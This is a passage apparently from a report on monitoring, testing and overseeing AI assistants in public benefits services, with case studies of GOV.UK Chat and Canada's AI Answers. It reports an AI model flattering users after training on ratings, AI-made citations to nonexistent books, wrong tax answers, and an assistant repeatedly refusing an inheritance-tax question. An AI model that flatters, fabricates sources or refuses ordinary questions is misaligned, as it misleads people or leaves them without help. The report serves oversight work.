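Claimants' ratings are a poor substitute for a random sample, because people often can't tell that an answer is wrong. Suppose 1% of claimants who get a right answer click thumbs-down, perhaps because they dislike the rule, and 2% of those who get a wrong answer click it. If 500 of 10,000 answers are wrong, the office receives 105 thumbs-down, 95 of them for right answers. If the number of wrong answers doubles, the total rises only to 110.

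User ratings can also rise when a system gets worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal, and that such data can favour agreeable answers. The update did well in OpenAI's prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. A benefits assistant might similarly get better ratings by telling more people that they qualified for a payment.

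Pop-up surveys have a different bias. A participant in one of the NIST workshops said people tend to ignore them unless they are unhappy. The office should read every complaint because complaints help it find particular faults, but it shouldn't calculate its error rate from them.

### A hosted model that degraded for a month

Anthropic's 2025 postmortem shows how an average can hide faults. On 5 August, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On 25 and 26 August, the company introduced two more bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes discarded the most probable next token. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change made the routing error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.

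Users had been complaining since early August, but the company found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation. Its benchmarks missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each bug also had different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports did not point to a single cause. The company fixed the routing on 4 September and reversed the other changes between 2 and 12 September.

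The benefits office's charts would hardly have been better at detecting this fault. Even if the routing error had made the answers to all the affected 0.8% of requests wrong, the office's error rate would have risen only from 5% to 5.8%. The ordinary chart with 50 answers a day would take more than four months on average to signal that increase. But the harm was concentrated, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too. About 30% of the users of Anthropic's coding assistant had at least one message misrouted. An operator is more likely to find such a fault by comparing groups of traces, such as those from different servers or software versions, than by watching the overall rate.

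A repair exposed the third bug. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a similar fault. They removed it in August because they believed they had solved the underlying problem, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper one. An office should therefore keep a test question for every fault it has fixed and ask all of these questions again after each change.

### Which changes need which tests

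Pan and colleagues write that the operator must document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest the affected parts. Xu and colleagues recommend testing the changed part first, then the component it belongs to, then the whole system.

| Change | Tests of the affected parts | Tests of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's model update | Citations, abstentions, refusals and output format; new confidence thresholds; the judge's error rates on the new answers | All fixed questions, several runs each, and adversarial tests |
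| New prompt | Each new instruction with and without the others | All fixed questions, with attention to omissions |
| Rebuilt index or new embedding model | Recall, permissions, dates, and a check that questions and documents use the same embedding model | All fixed questions |
| Edited source page | That search returns the new text and no longer returns the old; conflicts with other pages; updated reference answers | Questions that depend on the page, plus a small random set |
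| New filter or threshold | Misuse caught and legitimate messages blocked | Harmless and harmful requests, with the filter on and off |

Changing two things at once makes a fault hard to trace. *AI Assurance* calls a simultaneous change of model and prompt the riskiest case and recommends testing each separately before testing them together. The combined test also matters. OpenAI's early assessment of its April 2025 update was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together may have made the model flatter users.

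Adding one sentence to a prompt can make a system perform worse. In April 2026, Anthropic told its coding assistant to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no problem. After the release, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days. It now runs a broad set of tests on every change to that prompt. A word limit would also be risky for a benefits assistant, because the model might leave out the exception for disability payments.

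In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that operators write down what their application requires, group test questions by type of risk, and reject any update that falls below the required standard in any group. In their small, manual trial with seven Claude models and 25 programming prompts, login and database code stayed stable, but tasks that required an exact data format often broke. One function passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers took this as a sign of an unannounced change by the supplier, but with only three to five runs per prompt, it could have been chance.

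The benefits office could set separate standards for eligibility, amounts, deadlines and abstention. It should also list the questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong, since a better overall score can hide these errors.

All this depends on knowing that something has changed. Eight of the nine suppliers in Abraham and Bucknall's study kept a public list of changes, but only two marked which changes were relevant to safety. Abraham and Bucknall propose that suppliers disclose any change to prompts, filters, retrieval or routing within a fixed time, and retest after a large enough change in abilities or refusals. For now, the office has to ask for such notice in its contract. It should also make sure the contract allows its scheduled tests, since six of the nine suppliers had terms that ban benchmarking or could discourage it.

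### Gradual release and rollback

A new version can pass every test and still fail in use, so the office should release it in stages, like the original pilot. Xu and colleagues describe running the new version in the background on real messages while the old one still answers them. Graders can then compare the two sets of answers. Once some claimants receive the new version's answers, the office should compare both versions over the same days, because questions can become harder for everyone after a news story.

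Rollback means returning to the previous version. The office has to store the old model version, prompt, index, embedding model and filter settings as one set, since restoring only some of them could cause the same embedding mismatch as in the nine-day incident. It also has to practise rolling back. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions late on a Sunday to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

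Some changes can't simply be reversed. The supplier may have retired the old model. Restoring last month's index would also restore last month's rules, so after an April change in the law, the office would have to rebuild the index from current pages using the old method. For these cases, the office needs a fallback that works without the new version, such as showing links to official pages and offering a caseworker.

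### When something goes wrong

Participants in the NIST workshops said it was often unclear what the plan was after monitoring detected an anomaly. The benefits office should set this plan before release and name the people responsible, with substitutes for nights and holidays.

An alarm from the control chart could go to an engineer and a benefits specialist, who would check within a day whether the errors are real and what they have in common. If they confirm a wrong statement about eligibility, an amount or a deadline, either of them should be able to stop the assistant from answering on that subject without waiting for a manager. If the assistant has exposed personal data, or nobody can tell how far a fault extends, the two reviewers should switch it off and alert the data protection officer and the head of the service. Restricting one subject is usually better than switching the assistant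 off, because caseworkers can't handle all 10,000 messages a week.

The traces then show who may have received a wrong answer. Suppose someone replaces the current earnings limit with last year's on 3 March and a caseworker notices on 12 March. About 13,000 messages arrive in between. The office searches the traces for the faulty passage's number and finds that the passage reached the model in 620 conversations. Specialists read those answers and find the wrong limit in 410. The search has to start from 3 March, when the fault began, because a search from 12 March would miss nearly everyone affected.

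If 150 of the 410 people left contact details, the office can write to them with the wrong figure, the right one, and what to do if they have already acted on the wrong one. It can't reach the other 260 directly, but it can put a notice on the website and in the assistant, and ask caseworkers to look out for people who relied on the old limit. Keeping no names protects privacy but makes it harder to contact people about errors. The office could let claimants leave an address for corrections and store it apart from the conversation.

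Suppliers' notices won't reliably tell people about the model changes and faults that affect them. During its 2025 incident, Anthropic posted updates on a public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), which named an additional affected model on 12 September and declared the incident resolved on 17 September. A developer might read such a page, but a claimant wouldn't know that it concerned her. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't announced its April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

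The office should test the repair like any other change and add the claimants' questions, with personal details removed, to its fixed set before it restores the restricted subject. It should also record the cause and how long the fault went unnoticed. If a caseworker found the fault before any alarm went off, the office needs both a corrected page and a new check, such as a daily comparison of every amount in the index with the specialists' table.

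## Human oversight

Nearly every safeguard in the benefits assistant relies on a person, such as the caseworker who takes over a doubtful case or the specialist who grades a sample of answers. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, and they judge it by how far it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that measure, a caseworker who approves every draft without reading it provides no oversight, even if the office's procedures list her as a safeguard.

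### Four forms of oversight

Staff can approve each answer before it goes out, review selected answers, supervise the service as a whole, or hear appeals afterwards.

| Form of oversight | What the person must see | What she must know | What she must be able to do | Errors that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | The question, the draft, and the passages with their dates | The rules, well enough to answer without the draft | Edit or reject the draft, or take over the case | Plausible errors, omissions, and mistakes that she and the model share |
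| Reviewing selected outputs | The same, plus the reason for the selection | The same, plus what the selection tends to miss | The same, plus pull similar answers for review | Errors in all the answers that nobody selected |
| Supervising the service | Error trends, complaints, graded samples and recent changes | The normal error rate and how the parts depend on one another | Stop one subject or the whole service without asking permission | Isolated errors, and harm done before a trend appears |
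| Hearing appeals | The decision, its legal basis, the trace and the claimant's account | The law, and how the system reached its answer | Reverse the decision, repair the harm and have the fault fixed | Errors that nobody appeals |

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a 2024 paper, gives four conditions that apply to all these roles. The person must have an action available that would prevent the harm, know enough to see when to take it, have enough control over their own work to carry it out, and want to do so. An approver with a quota of 30 drafts an hour may have the controls and passages they need but no time to use them.

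Sometimes overseers have no power. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of the algorithm that the exams regulator Ofqual used to set school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group couldn't change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

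Claimants can appeal only if they know there is a decision to appeal. California's counties must send people a notice explaining the legal basis for each food assistance decision. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), this notice is often the only public justification of how a county applied the rules. The benefits assistant sends no such notice with its answers. If it wrongly tells a claimant that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply, leaving her no decision to appeal. People therefore need a way to challenge the assistant's answers as well as formal decisions.

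### What checking costs

Suppose 300 of the week's 10,000 answers are wrong. Reviewers spend two minutes on each answer they check and spot 60% of the errors they see. The office can have them check every answer or only the 10% that software has flagged as doubtful, which contain 60% of the 300 errors.

| | Every answer | Flagged tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Staff time per week | 333 hours | 33 hours |
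| Wrong answers among those checked | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong answers caught | 180 | 108 |
| Wrong answers that reach claimants | 120 | 192 |
| Staff time per error caught | 1 hour 51 minutes | 19 minutes |

Checking every answer would occupy about nine full-time staff. It would take 300 more hours a week than checking only the flagged tenth and catch 72 more errors, which is just over four hours per additional error. Reviewers also reject some correct answers. If they reject 2% of them, a full check would reject 194 good answers a week, more than the 180 bad ones it would catch. Checking only the flagged tenth would reject 16 good answers.

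Reviewers could spend some of the hours saved on slower checks. If spending six minutes on each flagged answer raised the share of errors they spotted from 60% to 90%, they would catch 162 errors in 100 hours. They would then catch nearly as many errors as with the full check, in less than a third of the time.

Approving every output makes sense when there are few outputs and an error would be hard to undo. If the caseworkers' assistant drafts 100 letters a week that reduce or end someone's housing support, checking each for ten minutes takes about 17 hours a week. For general questions from the public, reviewing a selection of answers is usually a better use of time, provided that the flag finds the errors. Groundedness checks miss errors in the source pages, so the office should also review answers about eligibility and deadlines, as in the pilot, and a random sample of the unflagged answers.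 Reviewing a sample of 300 takes ten hours, and the sample would contain about four errors. Finding them protects few claimants but helps staff see what the flag misses.

Supervision is necessary for any live service, but it can replace checks on individual answers only where errors do little harm and are easy to correct, such as errors about opening hours. Appeals are necessary wherever money or legal rights are at stake, but they can't be the main safeguard because many people will believe a wrong answer and so won't appeal.

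### How often people accept wrong advice

The 60% detection rate in the example is an assumption, and automation bias could make the real rate much lower. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes between following incorrect advice and missing a problem because the software didn't flag it. A reviewer of flagged answers may make the second mistake if she starts to take the lack of a flag as a sign that an answer is right.

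*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the county's situation. Between May and July 2025, the researchers asked 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions each about California's food assistance programme. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance, which let them set the accuracy of each caseworker's chatbot anywhere from 53% to 100%.

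Caseworkers alone answered 49% of the questions correctly. With chatbot suggestions they averaged 70%, and with the best chatbots, which were 96% to 100% accurate, they reached 76%. On the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38% with no suggestion, 73% with a correct one and 18.5% with a wrong one. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds on the easy questions, but only four of the 35 were easy.

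The caseworkers could hardly tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. Caseworkers reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and agreement didn't vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. They also rejected good advice, and even with a perfect chatbot they got only 65% of hard questions right. The chatbots raised overall accuracy because their advice was often better than the caseworkers' own knowledge, not because the caseworkers filtered out the errors.

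If the county's reviewers corrected only 18.5% of the wrong answers, the full check would take 333 hours and fix about 56 of the 300. They would probably do better, because Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to look anything up, chose difficult questions and showed no source passages. No real claimant depended on the answers, and 37% of participants failed an attention check. The researchers kept those people in the main results because caseworkers' attention is often divided at work too.

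Expertise reduces overreliance on AI suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions had a high error rate and the product was simulated, so these figures don't predict how often AI errors would mislead radiologists in a hospital.

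*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect among pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched from their initial judgment to the AI's in 67. These switches corrected 29 errors and introduced 38, so about 7% of all assessments had a harmful switch. That rate stayed the same under time pressure, but the estimates were further from the truth.

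Such results may differ partly because of who takes part. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it used experts on tasks from their own work. Several of the nine that did used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. This is some of the best evidence that review can work, but it has limits, because Gosciak and colleagues' participants were working caseworkers and still followed wrong suggestions. Those caseworkers cover many benefit programmes, and only 4% said they were very familiar with the material. A reviewer of housing answers should therefore be a specialist in housing support.

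### What helps people check

Earlier experiments cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance on an AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. A fluent explanation of the earnings rules may therefore be little help to a caseworker. She would get more from seeing the exact sentence that states the limit, with its date, beside the figure in the draft.

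Caseworkers can use citations for this kind of checking, but they still have to open them. Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier work in which citations increased people's trust, and they are now testing whether citations also improve accuracy. More trust would help caseworkers who reject correct answers but harm those who accept wrong ones.

There is little evidence that general warnings work, and they can make people distrust correct advice. EDPS recommends showing confidence scores. These can help when a low score points to a real error, but Gosciak and colleagues note that the scores may not improve accuracy when people and models tend to get the same questions wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a Lahore University of Management Sciences trial registered in 2026, is testing colour-coded confidence signals, along with information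 about the model's overall accuracy, on 50 physicians.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation has better support. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that have reduced over-reliance. It differs from making people wait, since a reviewer can spend a delay doing nothing. For a question about part-time work, the caseworker could write down which rules and exceptions apply before opening the draft. If she has written "disability payment" and the draft doesn't mention it, the omission is easy to see. This takes longer than reading a draft, so the office might require it only for answers about eligibility. It also won't stop every error, since the pathologists had made their own estimates first and still switched to wrong ones.

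### The Deloitte Australia report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, under a A$440,000 contract, to review the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework. Under the framework, jobseekers can lose payments for missing their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. The report cited books that don't exist and attributed a made-up quotation to a judge.

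Emails that DEWR later released show that an official checked the footnotes before delivery and, on 1 July, sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers, but none concerned whether a source existed or supported the text.

Newsday (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, warned about errors in the report. In August, a journalist told the department about specific errors. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also attributed a quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a federal court order in the *Amato* case, about an unlawful welfare debt, but the order had no such paragraphs. The case number it gave belonged to an unrelated migration case.

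Deloitte told the Department of Finance on 2 September that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. Correspondence from DEWR shows that it had approved AI tools only for analysing software code. Deloitte had apologised for the faulty references without telling DEWR that AI was the cause. DEWR asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. After an internal review led by its chief risk officer, Deloitte corrected the report and maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. In an October apology to DEWR, Deloitte's chief executive wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). In November, Fortune (2025) reported similar faults in a Deloitte report for a government in Canada.

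These errors were easier to catch than most of the benefits assistant's errors would be. A reviewer could have found the false quotation by opening the court order, and she had no two-minute deadline. It seems that no named person was assigned to open each source and compare it with the text. The department's staff did this afterwards, marking each reference as accurate or in need of review. The county should assign someone to do the same check on any long document that its caseworkers write with AI before releasing it.

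### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can detect and correct an algorithm's mistakes, while the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. As a result, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human reviewer, and the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

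Green would place the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject that justification. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes a more recent remark by Green that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

One view is that reviewers often fail because their jobs are badly designed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and research on job design to argue that overseers need work they find meaningful and the chance to master it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during review, rotation between tasks, and two independent reviewers for decisions with serious consequences.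 It also says staff should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

A second reply is to measure whether reviewers catch errors. The EDPS checklist proposes tracking how many errors they detect and how often they override the system. The override rate is hard to interpret alone, because a low rate could mean that the system makes few errors or that reviewers aren't reading the drafts. Planted errors can show which is true. Suppose the office mixes 50 drafts with known mistakes into a month's reviews, with a safeguard that keeps them from reaching claimants. If reviewers catch 30, the detection rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The office should also count wrongly rejected drafts, because reviewers could catch every error by rejecting everything.

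Reviewers also disagree with one another. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people judged the same 60 test cases from an application built on language models and agreed on 83%. They would have agreed on about 74% by chance, so their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.36.

Giving reviewers better jobs and measuring their performance answers much of Green's first objection, but only if an agency acts on bad results. If reviewers catch 20% of planted errors, an agency that keeps the system running and cites its reviewers as a safeguard is doing what Green describes. EDPS comes close to Green's position, stating in its checklist that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm shouldn't be in production. The remaining disagreement is mainly about who must prove what, and when. Green's demand for evidence before adoption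 seems right for systems that decide whether people get benefits. The benefits office could meet part of that demand by running the planted-error test during its pilot.

Green's argument applies less directly to tools that advise a person who would otherwise work alone. In Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, even chatbots that were right only 53% to 73% of the time raised caseworkers' average accuracy from 49% to 57%. Such a tool can be useful even though its users are poor at spotting its errors. The same reasoning does not apply to the benefits assistant that answers the public directly, because its reviewer is there only to catch mistakes.

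### Handing a conversation to an official

An assistant can hand a case to a caseworker only if someone has built a way for it to do so. The EDPS points out in its 2025 paper that a system can detect high uncertainty and still carry on if it has no mechanism for passing the case to a person. The paper's example is a welfare system that should alert an official when income records conflict with what a claimant has declared. Pan and colleagues list several ways AI systems fail, including escalating too late and losing information as it passes along a chain.

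Suppose a claimant who receives a disability payment writes to an AI assistant at six on Friday evening, nine days after starting a part-time job. She has until Saturday to report the job. The assistant explains the earnings limit, finds nothing about people who receive both payments, and offers to connect her with a caseworker.

- The claimant's own words, in her own language, with any translation marked as such.
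- The facts she gave, including the date she started work and the disability payment.
- The reason for the hand-off, which is that the guidance doesn't cover her combination of benefits.
- Saturday's deadline, displayed prominently enough to move her up the queue.
- What the assistant told her, kept separate from any draft that a filter withheld.
- The passages the model used, with their dates and the version of the index.
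- A way to contact her, and her consent to use it.

A model-written summary can save time, but it shouldn't replace the conversation. If the caseworker reads only "asks about the earnings limit for part-time work", she may repeat the assistant's omission. The screen should show the claimant's question and facts first, then the assistant's answer, so the caseworker can form her own view. It can also hide personal details she doesn't need. Before she opens a case file or discusses a payment, she has to confirm the claimant's identity, because the public website hasn't done so.

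*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' information for specialists. Researchers trained a classifier to tell the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's output from those of doctors who hadn't, and it did little better than guessing. The doctors apparently didn't copy the chatbot's assessments, which gives some reassurance that experts can receive a hand-off from an AI system and still use their own judgment. However, the classifier could also have done poorly because the doctors made little use of the chatbot's output.

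On Friday evening, the assistant should also tell the claimant that the office is closed, when someone will reply, and that she can report the job online now without waiting for an answer about her payments. If the office's rules allow it, her Friday message could count as the report. Without either safeguard, she could still face a penalty even if the hand-off works on Monday.

Hand-offs can take more staff time than reviews. In the earlier example, the output check withheld 890 drafts a week. At ten minutes each, those cases take 148 hours, compared with 33 hours for reviewing the flagged tenth. If the office has too few caseworkers, people will give up while they wait. If 15% do, about 130 people a week will get no answer, but a log that records each transfer as a success won't show this. The office should count a hand-off as complete only when a caseworker has answered the question.

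## What government assistants have shown in use

Three national governments have let the public use assistants like the invented county's. The United Kingdom and Canada have published results from their trials. The United States launched its assistant in September 2026, and within a day its answers to some political questions had changed.

### How GOV.UK Chat works

GOV.UK Chat uses the guidance on GOV.UK, the British government's website, to answer questions. The Government Digital Service, which runs the site, built a first prototype in July 2023 and added the assistant to the GOV.UK app in 2026. The most detailed public description is a transparency record from DSIT, the UK's technology department.

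The site has more than 700,000 pages, of which about 100,000 go into the index. Software removes document types that are likely to contain personal data, along with material that doesn't suit a chatbot. The remaining pages make roughly 700,000 chunks. When an editor publishes or changes a page, the publishing system sends the new text to the index without waiting for a nightly rebuild.

DSIT and the Government Digital Service describe these main steps for each question.

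1. Fixed rules look for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If they find one, the system rejects the message and tells the user why.
2. A guardrail blocks inappropriate questions. A language model also sorts messages by intent, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that the guidance can answer, and picks a response from a fixed set of strategies.
3. The search step finds the chunks closest in meaning to the question. A second step reorders them with weights for each type of document, which the team set after reviewing every type on GOV.UK.
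4. A Claude model from Anthropic drafts an answer from the chunks, each labelled with its page description and headings, and lists the pages it used.
5. A second guardrail, also a language model, checks the draft's tone and quality and whether it gives advice.

The team designed GOV.UK Chat to give information but not advice. The two are hard to separate when someone asks what a rule means for their income, and several of the faults outside testers found came from such questions.

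### What the pilots measured

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90% at the latest. The service credits this rise to its data scientists' work and to better models.

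Graders counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published content, and many of the answers that failed addressed part of the question. Both specialists and software graded answers, but the service doesn't report what share each graded or how often they agreed, so outsiders can't correct the 90% for the software's errors.

The assistant answers 88% of the questions within its scope. The team had added clarifying questions after noticing that some people phrased a question ambiguously and got no answer. If the 90% covers only the questions that the assistant answered, then

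accurate answers / in-scope questions = 0.88 × 0.90 = 79%

It is unclear from the source how the graders counted unanswered questions. If they had counted every one as a failure, accuracy on the same questions could not have exceeded 88%. If they had counted every one as accurate, 78% of questions would have received an accurate answer. Unless the two published figures come from different sets of questions, roughly four in five is probably the better estimate of how often users get an accurate answer.

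The app's users got access without publicity on 26 March 2026, seven weeks before the official launch on 14 May. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in that time, and that performance matched the recent pilot. If all those questions were in scope, about 1,300 answers fell short of the service's standard. The published figures don't show how many of these answers were about money that someone owed rather than something minor.

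The satisfaction figures are much less certain. In a survey of app users, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied with it. The service lists only 45 survey responses for the app pilot. If the percentages come from those, each has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points.

An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average. Satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster answers, so the team is considering showing the text as the model writes it. This would require redesigning some guardrails.

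Users tried to manipulate the assistant 508 times during the two pilots, or about once for every 52 questions, and the service reports that its guardrails stopped every attempt. By the 3/*n* rule, this result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.6%, a limit that applies only to similar attempts.

In a written answer to Parliament, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra likewise states that the system prevented every attempt in the October 2025 pilot. DSIT more carefully reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and a separate security check both found the assistant resilient but warned that nobody can guarantee every attempt will fail. Neither account gives the number of legitimate questions that the guardrails blocked.

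### What outside testers found

The day after the launch, The Times reported criticism from Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* retells one exchange from that report. Asked what would happen to a person's tax-free childcare if her income rose from £99,000 to £100,000, GOV.UK Chat reportedly replied that she would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting her at that level.

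The scheme does have a limit, and a parent loses eligibility if her expected adjusted net income, which can include more than her salary, exceeds £100,000. The assistant's conclusion may have been right, since an income of exactly £100,000 isn't over the limit, but its reason was wrong, and one more pound would have made her ineligible. A grader who checked only the conclusion might have passed this answer. The assistant also didn't ask about her other income, although the team had built it to ask clarifying questions when requests were ambiguous.

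*GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) mentions a second disputed answer, about capital gains tax, in the same newspaper report. Neidle called the answers misleading. DSIT disagreed, telling National Technology News (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*) that the assistant had responded appropriately to Neidle's questions.

*The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), reports similar faults in a May 2026 test of common tax questions. The assistant correctly explained that £5,000 of bank interest doesn't by itself require a tax return, but wrongly said that giving a house to a sister creates no capital gains tax. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value.

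A third answer was partly right. The group asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter fuel payment, and the assistant first answered with a confident no. Repayment depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so someone with that pension and £3,000 of other taxable income would have to repay. Later in the answer, the assistant suggested checking the threshold, but a reader might stop after the first line.

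LITRG found accuracy below 90% but gave no figure, and acknowledged that its sample was small. Its result doesn't contradict the official one, because tax questions may be harder than average. Another possible reason for the lower accuracy is that the assistant uses general guidance but not the manuals of HMRC, the tax authority, so its index may lack some of the detail behind a rule (Tax Adviser, *The new GOV.UK chatbot*, 2026).

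An assistant can leave out relevant guidance even when that guidance is available to it. When the consumer group Which? asked about tax on rent, the assistant gave the main allowance and deadlines but omitted new digital reporting rules for landlords earning over £50,000. When asked directly about those rules, it explained them in detail.

When a Which? writer asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, the assistant twice replied that it couldn't answer or give advice. On the third attempt, it reported that the response hadn't met the content guidelines. The first two refusals probably came from the step that sorts questions by intent, and the third from the output guardrail. The refusals may have been intended, since the question is close to a request for advice, but they leave people with such questions without help. Some pilot users wanted to speak to an adviser with access to their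 records. The Government Digital Service is working on a way to transfer users to departments' support staff but doesn't yet offer one.

According to Which?, a user who acts on a wrong answer generally still owes the tax and may also owe a penalty. HMRC may be bound by its wrong advice only if relying on it was reasonable and enforcing the law would be extremely unfair. Few users are likely to meet that test, because the app repeatedly tells them to check its answers.

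The government's messages about reliability are mixed. Its press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promises "clear, reliable answers instantly", while *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) calls the tool experimental and tells users to double-check its answers. The site's reputation may also weaken that warning. In the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

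The transparency record has become less useful. In June 2026, a month after the launch, DSIT's page still described a four-week test for at most 2,000 users, after which access would end. It names the exact model version, Claude Sonnet 4, but the team built the system to allow a switch to newer models, so readers can't tell from the record which model it uses now.

### Canada's AI Answers

For each question, Canada's AI Answers assistant searches government websites and downloads the pages it needs, and a language model, GPT-4.1, answers from them. The Canada.ca Experience Office, which develops the assistant, chose to fetch pages live because government pages change often. Ten federal institutions have their own prompts.

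The design proved useful on 4 November 2025, when the government announced its budget. The team added special instructions within an hour, then tested questions and corrected links as soon as the budget pages appeared. The team reports that every public question about the announcement received a clear and accurate answer. Such quick changes leave little time for the full tests a new prompt needs, so teams have to watch the answers closely afterwards.

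The office ran three trials.

| Trial | Questions | Answers graded | Reported accuracy | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, June to July 2025 | 1,763 | 800, or 13% of questions (about 229) | 94% | 88% |
| 2, October to November 2025 | 2,866 | 994 | 95% | 77% |
| 3, December 2025 to January 2026 | 3,222 | 1,155, of which 174 automatically | 96.7% | 65% |

The office gives two incompatible figures for how many of the first trial's questions experts evaluated. One is 800, which would be 45% of them, and the other is 13%, or 229 questions. The lower figure fits the office's overall total of 30% of 7,851 questions. Adding 229 to the 994 and 1,155 questions evaluated in the other trials gives 30%, while adding 800 gives 38%.

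The strength of the evidence that accuracy improved depends on how many answers the graders checked in the first trial. If they checked 800 random answers, the rise from 94% to 96.7% is larger than chance would normally produce. If they checked 229, it could easily be chance. The trials also differed, since the office invited people from two web pages in the first and 112 in the third, and the subjects changed.

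The 174 automatic grades in the third trial, which came from software that compared answers with similar ones, make less difference. An accuracy of 96.7% means about 38 errors in 1,155 answers. Even if all 38 were among the 981 answers that people graded, that group's accuracy would still be 96.1%.

Accuracy scores depend heavily on how accuracy is defined. In the Canadian assistant's second trial, 95% of answers contained no error, but only 80.5% were "golden", meaning fully correct and useful. The other 14.5% had a lesser fault. In the third trial, graders most often complained that a citation pointed to a general topic page instead of the exact page a person needed. GOV.UK Chat scored 90%, but its graders failed answers that were merely incomplete, so the score doesn't show that it is less accurate than the Canadian assistant.

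Positive feedback fell from 88% to 65% while reported accuracy rose. The office doesn't explain the fall, and says satisfaction stayed strong even though the third trial covered more complex subjects. These figures are another reason not to measure accuracy by ratings, especially since users choose whether to try the assistant or rate it. On the pages about flu and measles, no more than four visitors in 10,000 clicked the invitation.

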